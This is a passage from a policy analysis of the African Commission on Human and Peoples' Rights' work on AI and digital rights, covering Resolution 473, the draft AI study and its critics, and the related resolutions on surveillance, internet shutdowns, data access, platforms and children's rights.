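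The recommendations to states include basing AI policy on human rights, measuring how ready the country is for AI, and training officials. The most consequential is to create an independent regulator with power to enforce human rights standards and hear grievances. Such a body could order the benefits agency in the earlier example to explain its scores, sparing the applicant years of litigation. Companies are advised to assess a system's effects on human rights before they develop or deploy it, make their products accessible, and open channels for complaints. None of the recommendations to states or companies has a deadline.

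ICNL wanted specific and feasible recommendations, and objected that the Commission could not easily bring about a convention on its own. That objection is only partly fair, because the declarations, the model law and the new posts are within the Commission's power. ICNL's better point is that the study's objectives included identifying how the Commission could use communications and state reports to deal with AI, yet its recommendations mention neither. A list of questions about AI for governments to answer in their state reports would have taken very little effort.

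### Other comments on the draft

The largest omission that ICNL identified is a section on privacy. The drafters often mention privacy in connection with surveillance, elections and children's data. They probably left out a separate section because they followed the articles of the Charter, none of which names privacy. ICNL replied that the Commission has repeatedly found the right implied in others, such as freedom of expression, so the drafters could have given it a section. ICNL also asked them to recommend that governments stop using facial recognition until safeguards are in place. The draft does not recommend this, although it says the technology's risks at public assemblies may outweigh its benefits.

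ICNL was also right about freedom of association. The relevant section mentions association in its title but deals almost entirely with demonstrations. It does not cover a government using software to track the funding of organisations that criticise it, one of ICNL's examples.

The complaint about missing examples is a little overstated, since the drafters describe the killing of an Ethiopian professor after incitement on social media and name several African start-ups. But most of their African examples in the chapters on individual rights are useful products. ICNL suggested looking at elections and the policing of assemblies in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, where it reported that attempts to use AI had harmed civic freedoms. Such cases would have helped the drafters decide which of the many risks they identify matter most.

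On several other points the draft already contains part of an answer:

| ICNL's request | What the draft contains |
|---|---|
| Cover sexual deepfakes that target women | A brief mention of non-consensual sexual images, with no discussion of attacks on women in public life |
| Give rural people a section of their own | Scattered references, and a footnote on Malawi, where 9.3 per cent of rural people have internet access against 40.7 per cent in towns |
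| Require openness when governments buy AI | A call for procurement standards that include people with disabilities, but no general rule on disclosure |
| Define the role of human rights institutions and campaign groups | A passage that makes the former monitors and the latter watchdogs, though neither has its own list of recommendations |

In *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025), the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) asked for rules that protect data privacy and ensure ethical use. The proposed model law would cover data protection, so the draft meets this request in outline. MISA also wanted governments to give AI priority in their plans for economic growth. The drafters are more cautious about this; they want AI to serve development but point out that many Africans have basic needs that AI cannot meet.

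### Still a draft

The communiqués of the Commission's ordinary sessions from May 2025 to July 2026 do not list the study among the texts it adopted. Fatou Krubally reported in the Gambian newspaper The Voice that the Commission adopted a different study, on climate change and human rights, at the session that ended in May 2026.

The commissioners also held extraordinary sessions in September and December 2025, and ACHPR's *Final Communiqué* (2026) scheduled the public part of the 89th session for 12 to 21 October 2026 in Dakar. It is unclear whether they considered the AI study at any of these meetings. Until they adopt it, the study lacks even the limited authority of soft law. A lawyer can still use its arguments and the case law in its footnotes, but cannot present its conclusions as the Commission's settled view.

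## The Commission's other work on digital rights

The Commission has done most of its other digital work through its Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information, the commissioner who monitors the rights in Article 9 of the Charter. Topsy-Sonoo, who holds the post, also helped lead the AI study, which is still a draft. Because her mandate covers expression and access to information, this work overlaps with Resolution 473 mainly on online platforms, surveillance and data.

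### The 2019 Declaration

The Commission already had a rule on AI when it adopted Resolution 473. Principle 39 of its *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019) says that states shall ensure that internet intermediaries use AI and algorithms in ways compatible with human rights law. Intermediaries are companies, such as search engines and social networks, that carry other people's content. Paragraph 1 of Resolution 473 applies much the same standard to everyone who develops or uses AI, including governments. Both texts are soft law, although the Declaration uses the language of duty, with "shall" throughout.

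The Declaration is more practical about content removal than the resolution is. States must require intermediaries to build human rights safeguards into their moderation, disclose requests for removal, hear appeals and offer effective remedies. States may not require intermediaries to monitor content proactively, and except in emergencies they need an order from an independent judicial authority to have content removed. A witness whose video of a killing is taken down could therefore appeal, but the evidence might still be lost because Principle 39 does not require the intermediary to keep a copy.

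Principle 40 begins "Everyone has the right to privacy", which gave the Commission some basis in its own soft law for listing privacy as a Charter right two years later. Under Principle 42, people can find out in detail how others process their personal information, object to it, and correct what is inaccurate or incomplete. The woman in the earlier example could use this to learn that the agency had recorded a blank where her address should be, but not how much the blank had counted against her, because the Declaration does not mention explanations of automated decisions.

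Principle 43 also requires each state to describe, in its periodic reports to the Commission, what it has done to comply. Those reports should therefore already cover how the state regulates platforms' algorithms.

### Surveillance and shutdowns

The Commission adopted Resolution 573, on mass and unlawful targeted communication surveillance, at its session in Arusha, Tanzania, from 20 October to 9 November 2023. According to the University of Pretoria's *Centre for Human Rights welcomes African Commission's resolution*, states should carry out only targeted surveillance that the law authorises, encourage technologies that enhance privacy, and give victims effective remedies. The resolution builds on Principle 41 of the Declaration, which prohibits indiscriminate collection of people's communications and requires a judge's prior approval for targeted surveillance. CIPESA, a group that works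 on internet policy in East and Southern Africa, welcomed the resolution in *Africa Commission Resolution A Boon For Fight Against Unlawful Surveillance* (2024) as timely because state surveillance had risen sharply.

These rules were written for calls and messages and do not cover facial recognition cameras in public places, so the Commission still has no dedicated instrument to address its concern about AI in policing. Its Committee for the Prevention of Torture in Africa has begun to look at the subject. Media Rights Agenda's *African Countries Using Digital Technologies to Repress Journalists, Others, Says ACHPR Committee* reports that the committee has called for papers on torture and digital surveillance, including facial recognition, biometric identification and spyware. The committee fears that these tools expose critics to arbitrary arrest and torture.

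The Commission adopted Resolution 580 at an online session from 23 February to 8 March 2024, according to Orji in *Advocates Push African Nations to Protect Digital Rights*, and called on states not to shut down the internet during elections. Chad and Senegal had already disrupted access that year, and at least 21 African countries had elections scheduled, Nasni Consultants' *ACHPR* (2024) reported. Principle 38 of the Declaration already prohibited such disruption at any time, so the resolution mainly repeated an existing rule for an election year.

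Governments have continued to restrict internet access. Topsy-Sonoo's *Intersession Report* (2026) describes a nationwide shutdown in Tanzania after the October 2025 election and a suspension of public internet access in Uganda on the eve of the vote on 15 January 2026. In February, Gabon reportedly blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms to prevent the spread of false information. The Commission sent urgent appeals to Uganda and Gabon. The report records replies from Algeria and Egypt on other matters, but none from Uganda or Gabon about the internet. The Commission also adopted Resolution 655 on the 2026 elections, and CIPESA welcomed the resolution in *A Fresh Continental Resolution Flags Rising Repression* (2026).

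This is discouraging for Resolution 473. A government only has to leave the network on to comply with the rule on shutdowns, but it needs money, trained staff and the cooperation of vendors to explain its automated decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because a president may have a stronger motive to silence an election protest than to hide how a grant is scored, and nobody knows how many shutdowns the Commission has prevented.

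### Access to data

The Commission's Resolution 620, the *Resolution on Promoting and Harnessing Data Access* (2024), urges states to handle data transparently and accountably "in this era of digitalization and increasing use of AI". Public institutions and bodies that receive public funds should publish their data by default, unless human rights standards justify withholding it. Private companies should do the same where there is an overriding public interest. The resolution expressly covers statistics and datasets, and it calls on states to address bias in automated decisions.

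Under Resolution 620, the applicant in the hypothetical case of the refused grant could argue that the agency should already have published the figures she needed to prove discrimination. She would still need a national law or a willing court to force the agency to publish them.

The Commission also told the Special Rapporteur to develop detailed standards. The African Alliance on Data Access, which had led the consultations with her, gave her draft guidelines in Pretoria in February 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Alliance on Data Access Presents Draft Guidelines to Special Rapporteur*. The commissioners reviewed the draft at the session that ended on 9 March, according to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026). The public could comment from 15 April to 14 July, three times as long as it had for the AI study.

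The French version, ACHPR's *Lignes directrices africaines sur la promotion et l'exploitation de l'accès aux données* (2026), describes itself as a non-binding instrument that offers an authoritative interpretation of states' duties under Articles 9 and 22 of the Charter. It offers governments a model for legislation, courts an aid to interpretation and companies a guide to good practice. It warns that AI and automated decisions can seriously harm human rights without transparency, oversight and remedies. It also criticises governments and companies for sometimes using data protection laws to block legitimate requests. An agency might refuse the grant applicant's request by citing the other applicants' privacy, though it could usually remove the names and release the totals.

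The draft defines automated decision-making, in the context of AI, as decisions taken without significant human intervention. This probably includes decisions where a clerk signs whatever the software recommends. It excludes those where the clerk reads the file, so the term covers fewer cases than paragraph 3 of Resolution 473. The draft also treats an identifiable group, including a community under customary or national law, as a data subject with a right to consent to the use of its data. For speakers whose recordings a company copies, that would be a start on the collective right the AI study called for, but someone would still have to decide who may consent for several million people.

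Topsy-Sonoo adds that the draft stresses access to online platforms' data for research in the public interest. MISA (2026) welcomed the draft but also asked for public impact assessments of large data projects before deployment, guidance on African datasets outside the continent, and regular revision of the guidelines. The impact assessments would help most with AI, because people could object to a scoring system before it was used to refuse anyone.

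The guidelines were still a draft in April, with blanks for the session at which the Commission would adopt them. The communiqué of the July session does not list them among the texts the Commission adopted or reviewed.

### Technology companies and information

The Commission adopted two resolutions on online platforms at a session that closed on 11 March 2025, according to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 82nd Ordinary Session* (2025). In Resolution 630, ACHPR's *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies* (2025), the commissioners express deep concern at companies' "recent regress" on information integrity, roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people find online. They reject community notes, the corrections that users attach to one another's posts, as a substitute for independent fact-checking, and object to the "weaponisation of a particular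 social network, and its related AI services". They do not name the network, but X, with its chatbot Grok, is the obvious candidate.

Resolution 630 is more specific about African needs than Resolution 473 was in 2021. Paragraph 2 of Resolution 473 calls on states to adapt all imported AI to African conditions. Resolution 630 calls for one testable adaptation, which is for companies to train their moderation systems to cover African languages. It also calls for enough people to assess content and hear appeals. A filter that cannot process Amharic will miss some incitement and delete some harmless posts, and a person who reads Amharic may catch both mistakes.

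In the preamble, the commissioners also call directly on companies to publish human rights impact assessments when they plan changes to their services, especially before elections, during health crises and where violence is possible. But in the only operative paragraph, the commissioners tell the Special Rapporteur to develop guidelines that help states monitor the platforms. Resolution 473 contains no instruction to companies to publish such assessments.

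Resolution 631, the ACHPR's *Resolution on working towards the assessment of public interest content* (2025), concerns factual news, education, local-language programmes and impartial election coverage. Broadcasters often have to provide these, but most new online services do not. The commissioners worry that platforms' algorithms favour sensational material and that generative AI is adding large amounts of content with little public value. They told the Special Rapporteur to consult widely and write guidelines to help states secure universal access to public service content, but the resolution places no duty on companies.

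Outside organisations are doing much of the drafting. Topsy-Sonoo reports that Media Monitoring Africa, now called Moxxi, is supporting the fact-checking guidelines and that the SOS Coalition is supporting those on public interest content. CIPESA's *Consultations Launched for African Guidelines on Ensuring Information Integrity on Tech Platforms* (2025) reported that Media Monitoring Africa and UNESCO had opened regional consultations on the fact-checking guidelines that year. The commissioners reviewed drafts of both sets in July 2026 but did not adopt them, according to ACHPR. The title of the fact-checking draft now includes "the Responsibilities of Technology Companies", which suggests that it may address companies as well as the states that monitor them.

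Governments may use such guidelines against their critics. Gabon reportedly cited false information as its reason for blocking social networks. In Egypt, prosecutors charged the human rights defender Aida Seif El-Dawla with spreading false news, according to Topsy-Sonoo. When The Gambia opened a national centre in April 2026 to respond to misinformation, Topsy-Sonoo joined in a letter that commended the centre but warned that its measures should not violate free expression. The guidelines need to make that limit enforceable, for example by assigning monitoring to a body independent of the government and leaving removal orders to judges, as the 2019 Declaration does.

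### Expression, AI and children

In 2025 the Commission also held a public consultation on freedom of expression and AI. In its submission of 23 July, MISA asked governments for AI laws with clear means of redress and for compulsory human oversight throughout the life of every AI system that affects fundamental rights. The oversight proposal is broader than paragraph 6 of Resolution 473, which covers technologies with far-reaching consequences, and could apply to the ranking of posts on a social network. MISA also wanted editors to review AI-generated news before publication and media organisations to label it.

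MISA complained that most international AI instruments are non-binding and leave out the perspectives of the Global South. Resolution 473 is also non-binding, but it does include those perspectives. The consultation has been less visible since then. Topsy-Sonoo's report on November 2025 to May 2026 describes progress on all three sets of guidelines but does not mention the consultation.

By contrast, a text on children is finished. The Special Rapporteur and her counterparts at the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted it on 4 May 2026 as the *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression*. It carries the authority of these four experts, but the full Commission did not adopt it.

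Its strongest demand is that states prohibit AI tools from creating and distributing sexualised images of children, with criminal penalties where appropriate, and treat such images as seriously as other child sexual abuse material. The experts also worry that children who rely heavily on chatbots for advice and companionship may develop distorted views of relationships and reality. They say companies should avoid addictive algorithms, prevent the generation of harmful content and build tools that encourage critical thinking. However, they warn that blanket bans on social media accounts may restrict children's expression disproportionately.

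Under the declaration, states and companies should assess how online services affect children's rights and make the assessments accessible to children, which states should do in a language that children understand. This resembles paragraph 3 of Resolution 473, but the assessments cover a whole service in advance and do not explain to a particular child why an algorithm made a decision about her. The declaration also leaves out adult women, whom ICNL had wanted the AI study to protect from sexual deepfakes. The Commission is studying digital violence against women separately, and it extended the deadline for that study in July 2026, according to ACHPR.

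### Evidence that anyone uses Resolution 473

In paragraph 5 of the resolution, the Commission asked the African Union for a regional regulatory framework, and the Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy is the closest response. A strategy sets goals that governments may pursue how and when they choose. Regulation would require, for example, a ministry to explain a refusal or a vendor to test its software, and would give an authority power to act if they did not. The Union can create binding rules through treaties, such as its 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data protection (the Malabo Convention), but these bind only the states that ratify them. Citing Resolution 473 in a strategy might give the resolution some political support, but would not make either text binding.

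State reports could provide better evidence. The Commission adopted concluding observations on Egypt in its session of February and March 2026, and on Kenya in July. Egypt's report covered 2019 to 2024, so the commissioners had good reason to ask what Egypt had done since the resolution. The communiqués list the observations but do not describe their contents, so they do not show whether the commissioners raised AI. The Commission says it has put online a database of the recommendations in its concluding observations, which should make it easier to check whether they mention AI.

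So far, no national law, policy or court judgment appears to rely on Resolution 473. The Commission's list of new laws and policies for the year to October 2025 covers subjects from fisheries to asylum but includes no AI law. The Commission counts 39 African states with data protection laws and 34 with authorities to oversee them. These may do more than the resolution to help someone whose application an algorithm has rejected, but the Commission does not credit the resolution with any of them, and some, such as Ghana's 2012 act, predate it.

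The Commission often does not cite Resolution 473 in its own work. Resolutions 620, 630 and 631 all mention AI, but none cites it. These omissions are stronger evidence of limited influence than missing citations in legislation, because legislators can borrow an idea without naming its source. The draft guidelines on data access do cite the resolution, as a sign of the Commission's commitment on emerging technologies.

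The Commission has similar doubts about its older standards. In 2024 it adopted Resolution 581, on the need to study how far states implement its soft law on access to information, according to ACHPR's *Adopted Resolutions*. *Protecting digital rights through soft law* (Ilori, 2024) examines how far states implement the 2019 Declaration.

### The view from the NGO Forum

On 19 October 2025, campaigners discussed AI at the NGO Forum, a civil society meeting held before the Commission's session in Banjul. According to ISHR's *NGO Forum*, participants pointed to the Malabo Convention, noted that many countries lack binding AI laws, and examined the gaps in Nigeria and Ghana. Stéphanie Lamy of Dadaïdes called AI "an extractive industry in Africa", which is close to the AI study's argument about data colonialism. ISHR asked for AI laws based on human rights, especially privacy.

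They were right about enforcement, but the content of the existing rules is less of a problem, at least for platforms and personal data, because the 2019 Declaration already covers appeals, surveillance and the correction of records in some detail. Automated decisions by public bodies, for which the main text is paragraph 3 of Resolution 473, lack substantive rules as well as enforcement.

The discussion also covered AI's economic opportunities and its potential for Africa's many languages. Both are reasons to write regulation carefully, though not to avoid it, because a small company building speech software in Wolof can afford fewer lawyers than a large foreign competitor. Wanyama, writing for CIPESA, is more positive about the existing texts and sees Resolution 473 and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact as "a unified agenda" for equity and sustainable development. The two have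 similar aims, but neither obliges a government to pass the kind of law whose absence the forum criticised.
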